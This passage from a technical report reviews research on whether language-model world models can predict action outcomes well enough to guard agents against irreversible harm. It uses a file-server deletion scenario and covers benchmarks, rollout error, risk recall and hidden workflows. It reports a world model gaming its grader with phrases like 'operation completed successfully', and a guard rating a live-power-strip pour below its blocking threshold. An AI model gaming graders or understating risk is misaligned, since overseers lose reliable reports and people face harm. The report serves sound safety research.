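In the third test, a language model plays a human driver and the guardrail gives advice in plain sentences. When the guardrail gave advice only at moments of danger, the simulated driver reached the goal in 64% of runs, compared with 45% without advice. For a simulated driver that ignored anything that didn't sound urgent, the success rate rose from 26% to 42%. The researchers told the guardrail which way to steer, so the result measures how well it can persuade a driver.

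The clearest evidence about refusal comes from the driving test, in which three ordinary language models drove the car. The researchers compared ReGuard with a conventional guard they had trained, which predicts whether the next step will end in failure and stops the car if so. The conventional guard had the lowest failure rate of all, but the simulation ended whenever it intervened, so a car heading for an obstacle at full speed counted as stopped. The runs it ended never reached the goal, and the success rate with this guard was no higher than with no guard.

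Adding a competent fallback to the conventional guard barely helped. The fallback was a steering model that had reached the goal in 82% of runs on its own, but here it had to wait for the guard's warning. The guard looked one step ahead, and by the time it predicted a collision, no steering could prevent it. Because a fallback needs a warning early enough to act on, ReGuard learns the monitor and the fallback together.

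The same problem arises on the office server, where the disk will fill up in three days if the agent refuses every plan. Clearing the cache is a poor way to free 50 gigabytes, but it is a harmless fallback that delays this by a day and a half, giving the manager time to find out what is in the folder. Somebody has to work out in advance what the fallback is and how late the agent can safely start it. Pandya and colleagues could leave that to training because their simulator could detect when the car had crashed. They acknowledge as limitations that the method needs such a simulator and that each guardrail covers a single fixed definition of failure, and they offer no formal guarantee. An office has no such simulator, so the agent would have to rely on a language model's predictions.

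## How accurately language models predict the next state

To keep predicted harm within a limit, the agent on the file server needs a world model that correctly predicts what its commands will do. Researchers test this by comparing a model's predictions with records of what an environment did after each action. Scores range from 0% to almost 100%. Much of that spread comes from how much the researchers told the model about the environment and what they counted as correct, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

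### GPT-4 on text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) reports the first large measurement of how accurately language models predict the next state. Its benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday and scientific processes, such as mixing paint or running a bath. Each state is a structured list of every object in the game and its properties. GPT-4 had to predict the next state from the true current state, the action and one or two worked examples, usually with a description of the game's rules.

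GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of transitions in which something changed. The researchers also separated the direct effects of an action from the changes that then happen in the environment. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the environmental change is that the cup fills. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and at most 49.7% of the environmental ones. When it had to predict both kinds in one step, it tended to focus on the action and omit the environmental changes. Most of its errors concerned properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

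This weakness matters for safety because many harms are indirect. Nobody may miss a deleted folder until an accountant needs it.

Four of the researchers did better than GPT-4, scoring 80% on transitions from the five games where GPT-4 had been worst at predicting direct effects. However, they had chosen the transitions so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right, so the 30-point gap doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

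### From one step to ten

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Wang and colleagues also made an estimate that applies to any world model. After ten steps, they calculated, average accuracy would fall to $0.599^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The general formula for a rollout of $H$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, is

$$\Pr[\text{all } H \text{ steps correct}] = p^H$$

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 100-step rollout will be entirely correct only about 37% of the time.

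The formula assumes that success at one step carries no information about success at the next. Nobody tested this on the benchmark, where GPT-4 always predicted a single step from the true state. The exact probability is

$$\Pr[C_1,\dots,C_H] = \prod_{k=1}^{H} \Pr[C_k \mid C_1,\dots,C_{k-1}]$$

where $C_k$ means that step $k$ is correct. The estimate replaces every factor with 0.599, which is too pessimistic if some environments are easier than others. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on half of all servers and 21.8% of the time on the other half. Its average is again 59.9%, but it gets ten steps in a row right about 41% of the time, almost always on the easy servers. GPT-4's accuracy did vary like this. In the comparison with people, it got 60% of the sampled transitions right in the bath game and none in a game about taking photographs.

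The formula also counts a rollout as a failure if any detail is wrong, although a planner may not need that detail. If the model gets the date on a log file wrong, the agent can still move the file safely.

In another respect the formula is too optimistic, because it gives only the chance of a first error. Once the model predicts a state wrongly, it bases its next prediction on that wrong state. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, measured how error rates change from step to step. Their agents work through graphs of dependent tasks and predict which ones each action will complete or cause to fail. For an agent that replans after every step, the share of steps with a wrong prediction or an invalid action rose from 24% at the first step to 39% at the tenth. If the rate had stayed at 24%, the formula would give a 94% chance of at least one error in ten steps. With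 the rising rates it gives 98%, though Song and Cai treat this only as a reference figure because the errors may not be independent. Most of their large-scale results come from a program that imitates GPT-4o mini's behaviour, since running the model that many times would have been expensive.

In a smaller-scale test, GPT-4o mini predicted 17.6% of the task statuses wrongly, yet the agent reached its goal in every completed run. On a different task, finding a path through a database of facts, 88.8% of the predicted statuses were wrong and the agent still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Wrong predictions rarely stopped the agent from succeeding because it saw the real state after each action and could correct its plan. An agent that deletes the only copy of the accounts also sees the real state afterwards, but it cannot recover them. Success on tasks where mistakes can be corrected is therefore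 poor evidence that a model's predictions are accurate enough to rely on when authorising irreversible actions.

A second predictor can catch some of these errors. Song and Cai trained a small neural network on true transitions from the same environment and asked the agent to revise its prediction or its action when the two predictions disagreed about what would change. This cut GPT-4o mini's wrong statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% on the task graphs, but only from 88.8% to 79.7% on the database task. The method also requires true transitions, which the task graphs could provide because a program computes every outcome.

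### Five environments and a stricter test

In the most thorough study of rollouts, *From Word to World* (December 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested language world models in five text environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, SciWorld of simple laboratory experiments, and TextWorld of adventure games. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in StableToolBench the model predicts what online tools will return. A prediction counted as correct only if the text of the next state and the signal for task completion both matched the record exactly.

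The researchers tested commercial models by prompting them with either no examples or three. They also fine-tuned two small open models on records of an agent's actions and the environment's responses. For each of the four interactive environments, they collected 40,000 to 70,000 runs, all with GPT-4o as the agent. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 single calls.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio of the fine-tuned model |
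|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not applicable |

Fine-tuning made a model with 7 billion parameters far more accurate than much larger models that were only prompted. Part of this gap probably comes from wording. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35.1% on ALFWorld, less than the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Three examples raised its score to 67.1%. That many examples can show a model how the environment phrases its replies, but can't teach it much about how kitchens work. On StableToolBench, no prompted model matched a single reply exactly. The fine-tuned model matched 48.9% exactly, and scored 79.2% when the researchers measured word overlap instead.

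Exact match is a harsh test. It is also a coarse one for assessing safety, because it counts a misplaced word and a failure to predict data loss as equally wrong.

The 99.9% score on ALFWorld also depends on information that a real agent would lack. On both ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers gave the world model a complete description of the starting state. On ALFWorld this included the contents of every closed cabinet and drawer, while the agent saw only the outside. The equivalent on the file server would be a list of every copy of every file and who needs it. Predicting the result of a deletion would then mostly be a matter of checking the list. WebShop and StableToolBench offer no complete description, and scores there were lower. They also kept rising with more data, up to about 70,000 runs on WebShop and up to 160,000 examples on StableToolBench, the most that the researchers tried,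 whereas about 20,000 runs were enough in the three closed environments. An office server resembles both kinds of environment, because its file system follows fixed rules but the world model would have no complete description of the people and programs that depend on it.

### Rollouts that work in the real environment

To test whole rollouts, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt a task inside the world model, with the model's predictions as its only feedback. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment and checked whether the task succeeded. The consistency ratio compares this with the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start:

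$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of replayed actions}}{\text{success rate in the real environment}}$$

On ALFWorld, the seven agents tested succeeded 61.5% of the time on average in the real environment. The actions they chose inside the world model succeeded 59.2% of the time when replayed in the real environment, a ratio of 0.96. On WebShop, the rates were 30.2% and 20.1%, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 on ALFWorld, because an agent sometimes chooses better actions in the world model than in the real environment.

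Single-step accuracy can be a poor predictor of how useful a rollout is. On TextWorld, the fine-tuned model predicted 70.6% of single steps correctly. If errors were independent, only about 3% of ten-step rollouts would be fully correct, yet the consistency ratio was 0.92. Many of the mismatches must have been harmless, since TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways. On WebShop, the single-step score was higher, at 79.1%, but the ratio was much lower. The model had to invent the shop's search results, and a plan to buy an invented product fails in the real shop. When the researchers started the rollout from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

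For the file server, this suggests that the agent should run harmless commands and use the model to predict the results of only the risky ones. The agent can list the folders and look for other copies without changing anything, so it doesn't need to predict those results.

The ratio is a limited measure of safety, though, because it records only whether the task succeeded. A rollout that frees 50 gigabytes but fails to predict the loss of the accounts would count as a success. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how well models predict such outcomes.

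Accuracy also depends on whose actions the model learned from. The training runs came from GPT-4o, and predictions were less reliable for weaker agents, which do things GPT-4o rarely does. To test this effect, the researchers trained two world models on SciWorld with 4,000 runs each, one using only GPT-4o's runs and the other using equal shares of four agents' runs. For GPT-4o mini, which was not among the four, the mixed data raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. GPT-4o mini rarely succeeds at all, though, and its replayed success rate rose only from 6.2% to 10.3%. The ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 across all the agents that had supplied no training data, and fell from 0.81 to 0.79 across those that had.

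Planning requires training data with a wider range of actions than most other uses of a world model, because a planner has to predict the results of actions that it may then reject. If the data comes only from runs by competent agents, it will contain few examples of the deletions that those agents avoid.

### Checking an action before taking it

Li and colleagues also tested the use most relevant to this report, which is checking an irreversible action before taking it. An agent on WebShop can't undo a purchase, so the world model predicted the result before each checkout. The agent went ahead only if the model predicted success. Otherwise it continued shopping, up to a maximum number of checks.

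All seven agents did better with the check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, and GPT-5 from 51% to about 54%. GPT-4 Turbo gained the most, rising from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but it fell to 25.6% with up to 50. The researchers think such declines occur because each check adds to the agent's context and changes what it does next, so the agent drifts towards situations that the model predicts less accurately.

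The gains are modest, and even with the check, the best agent failed at 35% of its tasks. The success rate also doesn't show how many bad purchases the check stopped, because a task can fail when the agent buys the wrong thing or when it never buys the right one. For an irreversible deletion, the manager would want separate figures for harmful actions allowed and harmless ones blocked.

### Training on the correct answer

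Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce recorded text word by word, which isn't quite the same as predicting the next state correctly. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore added reinforcement learning in *RLVR-World*. The model writes several predictions for the same transition, a program computes a reward for each by a fixed rule that compares it with the true next state, and training makes the better predictions more likely.

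On ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an overall accuracy of 32.9% with fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exact correctness raised this to 57.0%, and a reward designed for the structure of the games raised it to 63.2%, close to the 64.8% reported for GPT-4.

The overall figure hides where the improvement came from. On transitions in which nothing changed, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 38.9% to 83.7%. On transitions in which something changed, it rose by less than 10 points, from 24.2% to 33.8%, while GPT-4 scored 51.6%. (This is lower than GPT-4's best score of 59.9% because it comes from a variant of the test in which GPT-4 listed only the changes.)

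These figures imply that nothing changed in about 59% of the test transitions. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would therefore score about 59% overall, beating the first version of the reinforcement-trained model and coming within six points of GPT-4. The same problem would affect a test on the office server, where most commands only list or read files. A useful test has to measure accuracy separately for commands that change something and commands that don't.

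The same method also improved predictions of web pages. A score that penalizes both missed changes and wrongly predicted ones rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. But when a web agent used the model to compare possible actions, its success rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%.

### Newer models and broader tests

By June 2026, researchers were training language world models on a much larger scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two models trained on more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments. The models cover seven domains, including command-line terminals, software engineering, web search and desktop computers. The team also built the AgentWorldBench benchmark from 2,170 real steps taken by strong agents. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with what happened and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism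 and completeness.

On this benchmark the larger Qwen model scored 58.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. These scores are average grades, not percentages of states predicted correctly, so they can't be compared with the exact-match scores above. The Qwen model led by only 0.4 points, and its own developers designed the benchmark. The gains from the special training are more informative: the larger version scored 4 points higher than the same model without it, and the smaller version scored 9 points higher. On web search no model scored above 38, because the content changes constantly and a model can't predict what a live page contains.

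The judge requires an exact match where the action and the history determine the answer, for example when a command prints a file that the agent wrote earlier. For anything that was in the environment beforehand, such as the contents of older files, a prediction only has to be plausible, which is fair because the model's input doesn't include those contents. On the file server, this looser rule would cover whether "backup_old" holds the only copy of last year's accounts. A model could get full marks for predicting that the folder contains outdated duplicates, and the planner would then delete it.

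The difference reflects what the models are for. The Qwen team mainly uses them to simulate environments in which other agents practise. An agent can learn to search through folders even if the folders are made up, but a planner needs accurate predictions of what is on the particular server it is using.

During training, the world model also learned to exploit part of its reward, which came from a language model that graded its predictions. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to get better grades. The team responded by checking some predictions with fixed rules and giving no credit for such phrases where an exact answer existed. A planner that judges safety from predicted text would be vulnerable to the same problem, since a false report of success makes a harmful command look safe.

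*Qwen-AgentWorld* also measures prediction accuracy more directly. The researchers searched an agent's written reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for explicit predictions of what a command would do, and compared them with the actual results. The share of predictions that were right in substance rose from 69.9% before training on next-state prediction to 78.3% afterwards. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and tried variations until time ran out. After the training, the model correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before looking at the route, and fixed the list of valid recipients instead.

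This setting is closer to the file server than any of the text games are, yet more than one in five of the agent's explicit predictions were wrong. That figure covers only the steps at which the agent happened to write down a prediction, for commands it was already considering. Larger or newer models may well do better, but across these studies accuracy depends heavily on whether the description contains the relevant facts.

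### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to predict well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a copy command sometimes leaves an incomplete copy, and we want to know how often. We give the agent a goal that it meets if it starts with action A and at most $k$ of the next $n$ copies are incomplete, or if it starts with action B and more than $k$ are. A competent agent starts with the action more likely to succeed. With $k = 0$ it will probably choose B, and with $k = n$ it must choose A. If the command fails 5% of the time and $n$ is 100, the agent switches from B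 to A at around $k = 5$. We can therefore infer the failure rate from where the agent switches, even if it has never stated one.

To make this precise, the theorem considers goals that consist of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. It assumes that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate $\hat{P}$ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

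$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. The theorem applies only to agents with some long-term competence, because an agent that pursues only immediate results can do so perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

The original proof assumed that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the theorem requires the agent to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, and the recovered model is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

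The result is less useful for planning under a safety constraint than the paper's title suggests, because the world model is only implicit in how the agent would choose between artificial goals. The proof does not imply that a language model, asked in plain words what a deletion will do, would give the answer that matches its choices. For example, an agent could act as if copies fail 5% of the time but write that they never fail.

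The bound is also weak for rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 1% may be off by about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat a 1% chance of losing the accounts as zero. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is suboptimal or handles only goals of limited length need not learn every low-probability transition.

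The theorem's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover irreversible harm, where safety constraints matter most. Both versions assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it can always return to an earlier state. The proof uses this assumption to have the agent try the same action in the same state repeatedly. If the agent deletes the only copy of a folder, no sequence of actions can restore it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

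### Actions that people chose and actions the agent would choose

A language model learns the effects of actions largely from records of what people did. Even if it learns those records perfectly, its predictions can be wrong for an agent that acts in different circumstances.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 recorded deletions of old folders. In 950 of them, the person had a backup. The records don't mention this, but it was often the reason why the person felt free to delete the folder. Data loss followed only the 50 deletions without a backup, so the model learns that a deletion leads to data loss 5% of the time. Now an agent uses this prediction on many servers, and 40% of them have no backup. If it deletes folders without checking, the two probabilities are

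$$\Pr[\text{loss} \mid \text{a person deleted}] = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 5\%$$

$$\Pr[\text{loss} \mid \text{the agent deletes}] = 0.60 \times 0 + 0.40 \times 1 = 40\%$$

If the manager had set a 10% limit on the chance of data loss, the agent would have passed its own check every time and still exceeded the limit by a factor of four.

Statisticians call this the difference between observing an action and intervening to bring it about. Unlike the people's decisions to delete, the agent's decisions carry no information about whether backups exist. More records of the same kind would only reinforce the model's estimate of a 5% chance of loss. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't expose the mistake either, because loss follows 5% of those deletions too.

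On SciWorld, the world model had seen too few of the actions that weaker agents take, and more varied runs helped. The problem here is different, because the model has seen plenty of deletions but lacks a fact that determines how they turn out. The text-game benchmark avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues recorded every valid action near the solution, including ones no sensible player would choose, and gave GPT-4 the full state each time. Records from real offices don't include the full state or such a complete set of actions. Published accounts may also distort the figure in the other direction, because people are more likely to write about a deletion that caused serious trouble than about one that went smoothly.

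The agent can solve the problem in this example by checking whether a backup exists and adding the answer to the description. If the records also show which servers had backups, the model can then predict that deletion will always lose data on a server without a backup and never on a server with one. Otherwise, somebody has to try the deletions on test copies of servers like those the agent will work on, chosen without regard to backups, and count how often data disappears.

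## Whether dangerous outcomes are foreseen and recognised

A safety check that predicts an action's outcome and then judges how harmful it is can fail to stop a harmful action in three ways. Suppose the agent proposes to delete "backup_old", a folder that holds the only copy of last year's accounts, and the check allows it. The model may have predicted that another copy would survive, although the description it received showed that there was none. It may have correctly predicted that the accounts would be lost, but the judging step then rated the deletion as harmless tidying. Or the description may not have mentioned that the folder held the only copy, so neither step had the information needed to detect the harm.

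The system needs a better predictor in the first case, a better judge in the second, and more investigation before it predicts in the third. A test that only counts how many dangerous actions the system allowed can't show which of these is needed.

### Why accuracy hides missed dangers

Suppose researchers test a predictor on 1,000 transitions, of which 20 are dangerous. It correctly flags 8 of the dangerous transitions and wrongly flags 10 safe ones.

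| | Flagged as dangerous | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous transitions | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Safe transitions | 10 | 970 | 980 |

The predictor labels 978 of 1,000 transitions correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%, but it recognises only 8 of the 20 dangerous ones, a risk recall of 40%. A program that labels every transition safe has a higher accuracy, 98.0%, even though its risk recall is zero.

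Recall alone is just as easy to score well on, because a program that flags everything reaches 100%. GPT-5 came close to this as a driving guardrail, when it flagged almost every safe action along with the dangerous ones. A test therefore also has to report the false-alarm rate, which in the example is 10/980, or about 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of dangerous cases and the share of safe cases that a predictor gets right. The predictor in the example scores about 69%, and a program that gives every case the same label scores 50%.

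Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend directly on how common danger is, but the reliability of a warning does. If $R$ is the recall, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $b$ the share of transitions that are dangerous, the share of warnings that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,b}{R\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

In the test, 8 of 18 warnings are correct, or 44%. On a server where only one transition in 1,000 is dangerous, the same predictor's warnings would be correct about 4% of the time. A manager who has to confirm every flagged command would read about 25 false alarms for each real danger, and might well stop reading the warnings. Benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than ordinary work, so they make warnings look more reliable than they would be in use.

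Zheng and colleagues argue that a guard for web agents needs a recall close to 100%. The leading language models they tested in 2025 caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions, such as exercising stock options and thereby incurring a tax bill. Newer models may do better.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Recall is calculated only from the dangerous cases, so adding safe transitions to the test doesn't make the estimate more precise. With 8 of 20 dangerous cases caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 19% to 64%. Even if the predictor had caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

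If a predictor misses a share $m$ of dangerous cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent ones without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% when $m$ is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the test needs 299 dangerous cases with no misses, which is also how many harmless rollouts a planner needs to show that a plan's risk is below 1%. With one miss, the test needs 473 cases.

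If 2% of transitions are dangerous, researchers have to collect about 15,000 at random to find 299 dangerous ones, and if one in 1,000 is dangerous, they need about 300,000. In practice they have to seek out dangerous cases or construct them, and constructed cases may be easier to spot than real ones. The cases also have to be independent, and 300 deletions of a backup folder that differ only in the folder's name are closer to one case than to 300.

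### Predicting violations several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues measured the risk recall of language world models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. In HarnessAudit, an agent does digital office work and must respect permissions and limits on who may see what, while IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. At some point in a run, the model received the history so far, the agent's next action and a set of safety policies. It predicted whether the agent would violate any of the policies, listed which ones, and gave a reason. The researchers compared these answers with labels on what the agent went on to do.

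The questions covered the next action and later ones, up to the sixth on HarnessAudit and the third on IS-Bench. Each label applies to only one action, so an earlier violation doesn't carry over to later labels. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a public summary, publish a version containing personal details, and then acknowledge that the job is done. Only the third action counts as risky, so a model that predicts a violation at the fourth is wrong.

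The study covered seven models, five on each benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and a Qwen-AgentWorld model. The models received either the full rules for the task or only rules extracted from a training subset. On IS-Bench, a third condition gave them only general safety advice. The models either judged the requested action directly or built a rollout by predicting one step at a time.

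Zhao and colleagues also scored whether a model predicted the right kind of violation. Among the cases that either the label or the prediction marks as risky, their measure, risk consistency, is the share in which the predicted and actual violations have at least one policy in common. The invented example has 30 such cases: 20 dangerous ones and 10 false alarms. If the predictor named a correct policy in 6 of the 8 dangerous cases it caught, its risk consistency would be 6/30, or 20%. This matters when the agent uses the warning to revise its plan, because a warning about the wrong problem will lead it to change the wrong part of the plan.

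The paper plots the scores as curves without listing their values, so its findings show the direction of differences more than their size. High accuracy often came with weak recall and weak consistency, especially on IS-Bench when the models had only extracted rules or general advice to work from. On HarnessAudit, several models' recall and consistency fell after the first action, even where their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Some less accurate models had steadier recall than more accurate ones. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well when it judged the requested action directly, and some IS-Bench curves recovered at later actions.

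For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, at the sixth action and with the full rules, the rollout had higher accuracy than direct judgement but lower recall and consistency. A developer who compared the methods on accuracy alone would have picked the one that misses more dangers.

However, the later predictions were harder than the ones a planner needs. The model was given only the first action, so it had to predict the agent's later actions as well as their outcomes. A planner checking a six-command plan supplies all six commands. Some of the decline may therefore come from wrong predictions of the agent's actions, and a test that supplied those actions would separate these errors from errors about outcomes.

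### From a predicted state to a judgement

Even when a model correctly predicts what an action will do, it still has to judge whether the outcome is harmful. Where written policies define harm, as in the system that Chen and colleagues built, the model has to decide which policies apply and how their wording relates to the predicted outcome. For example, the rule that the company must be able to audit access to its files doesn't mention logs. To recognise that deleting the logs would break this rule, the model has to work out that nothing else on the server records who opened a file.

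Vague policies make dangerous outcomes much harder to recognise. "Do not delete important files" leaves open whether an eleven-month-old log is important, and two sensible employees could disagree. A strict reading would block most of the clean-up, while a lenient one would allow the log to be deleted.

Vague rules also make the test results hard to interpret, because recall and precision depend on what counts as harm. Suppose the 20 dangerous transitions in the invented example come from a narrow reading of the rules, and a broader reading counts 60 as dangerous, including all 18 that the predictor flagged. The predictor's recall then falls from 40% to 30% and its precision rises from 44% to 100%, even though its predictions haven't changed.

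More specific rules seem to help, though they only cover harms that somebody has thought of. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, access to the full task rules could improve recall and consistency, even where it didn't give the highest accuracy. A full rule for a household task might name the object and where it has to go, whereas general advice might be to check that objects are stable.

Models also recognise a danger more easily in a summary than in the full record of events. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 risky runs in which agents used tools simulated by a language model. They had a language model write a short abstract description of each run. One described a user with a nearly full disk who asked for help freeing up space, and an agent that deleted files without checking whether they were important. Nine models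 from 2023 to 2025 each recognised more than 98% of the risks when they read such descriptions, but between 60% and 88% when they read the full records of the same runs.

The summaries probably made the risks much easier to recognise. The phrase "without verifying their importance" states the mistake directly, while the full record only shows a delete command among the other steps. The model that wrote the summaries was also looking for known patterns of risk. Because every run in the test was risky, a model that always answered "risky" would have scored 100%, so the test could not measure false alarms.

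Even so, the comparison suggests that a prediction should specify what the action will destroy and what the agent has failed to check. Tang and colleagues built a version of this, in which one step rewrites the situation in abstract terms and another judges the proposed action. With this method, GPT-4o acted completely safely in 72% of cases, compared with 54% when its prompt only contained safety guidelines, though a language model again did the grading.

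A dangerous action can fall below the blocking threshold even when the model has recognised the hazard. In one household run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried this, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model identified the strip as still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and gave as one reason that pouring was the core of the task. The agent poured the water, and the run failed its safety check. The importance of the task had apparently lowered the estimate of harm, which keeping cost separate from reward is meant to prevent.

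### Counting lost options

Measures of what an action makes impossible could catch some harms that no written policy mentions. Suppose the manager lists ten requests that staff might make over the next year, such as producing last year's accounts, answering a tax inspector or restoring a crashed program. For each request $g$ in this list $G$, the model estimates the probability $V_g$ that the company could meet it, both in the current state $s$ and in the predicted state $\hat{s}_a$. The cost of the action is then the average loss:

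$$c_{\text{options}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max\big(0,\; V_g(s) - V_g(\hat{s}_a)\big)$$

If deleting "backup_old" makes two of the ten requests on the list impossible, the accounts and the answer to the tax inspector, the loss is 0.2. Clearing the installation cache causes no loss, because the server can download the files again. The manager doesn't need a rule about backup folders, but the list must include a request that depends on them. Serious losses also need more weight than trivial ones, or the average will understate them.

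A simpler measure is whether the agent could restore the earlier state, and how difficult that would be. This differs from measuring harm, because a routine email is harmless but can't be unsent, while an administrator can end an outage that has already delayed everyone's pay. Reversibility may therefore work better for setting how strict the check should be. A system could block reversible actions at a risk of 0.7 and irreversible ones at 0.3, which would have stopped the second attempt to pour. The safety value that Pandya and colleagues train their guardrail to estimate is related, because it shows whether the agent can still avoid a predefined failure.

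None of these measures corrects a wrong prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that another copy of the accounts exists, deleting the folder will appear to be reversible and to remove no options.

### Facts missing from the description

When the description leaves out the fact that makes an action dangerous, a better model doesn't help. Suppose an agent is considering deleting 100 old backup folders, five of which hold the only copy of something, and its descriptions of the folders are the same in every relevant respect. A predictor can't distinguish the five from the rest using these descriptions. If it flags each folder with probability $q$, then on average it catches a share $q$ of the dangerous deletions and raises false alarms on the same share of the safe ones. To do better, the agent has to get more information about the folders.

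*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) studies this in a realistic copy of the software that companies use to manage staff, equipment and support requests. The copy contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows, which the agent can't see. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, bringing their total above three items. A hidden workflow then lowers the employee's security clearance. At the lower clearance, equipment the employee already holds breaks the rules, which triggers a second workflow. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

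The researchers gave four models 50 tasks with constraints like this. In one condition, the agents saw only the replies from their tools. In the other, they also received a log of every change in the database after each action.

| Agent | Completed, tool replies only | Completed without a violation, tool replies only | Completed, with logs | Completed without a violation, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
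| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When the agents saw only tool replies, most of the completed tasks involved a violation. (With 50 tasks, 2% is a single task, so the differences between models mean little.) The logs helped every model, so missing information was part of the problem, but about half or more of the completed tasks still broke a constraint when the agents could see all the changes. Logs also arrive after the action, too late to prevent an irreversible one. According to Gupta and colleagues, many companies wouldn't provide them, because logs are slow and expensive and need special access.

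The models also had to predict, before an action, how it would change the database, and they scored below 30%. They tended to predict too few changes and to miss side effects. One sample action in the paper caused 88 changes across four tables. But a prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the table, the column and both values, and the researchers attribute 73.5% of errors to confusing the name of a person or object with its internal identifier. Many of the wrong answers may therefore have described roughly the right change in the wrong form.

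A separate set of 50 recorded runs tested whether models could find a violation and the action that caused it. The logs increased their accuracy by up to ten times. Domain experts designed ten of these runs, and the researchers produced the other 40 by varying those ten, so the set is closer to ten independent cases than to 50.

A company can tell the agent about some hidden rules. *World of Workflows* recommends that agents also try small actions to see what they trigger, which would be safest on a test copy of the system. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) proposes a ledger with two parts. One holds lasting knowledge about hidden rules and side effects, and the other tracks the current state of the task, recording only changes supported by evidence. On the file server, an entry might read "backup_old: other copies not yet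 checked". The model would then have a reason to treat the deletion as dangerous, instead of guessing whether other copies exist.

### What robots cannot see

Experiments on robots rather than on text show most clearly how missing information affects a safety check. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses latent world models, which compress camera images into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. It distinguishes an estimation gap, where the robot can't detect whether it is currently breaking the constraint, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure that has happened but couldn't have predicted it.

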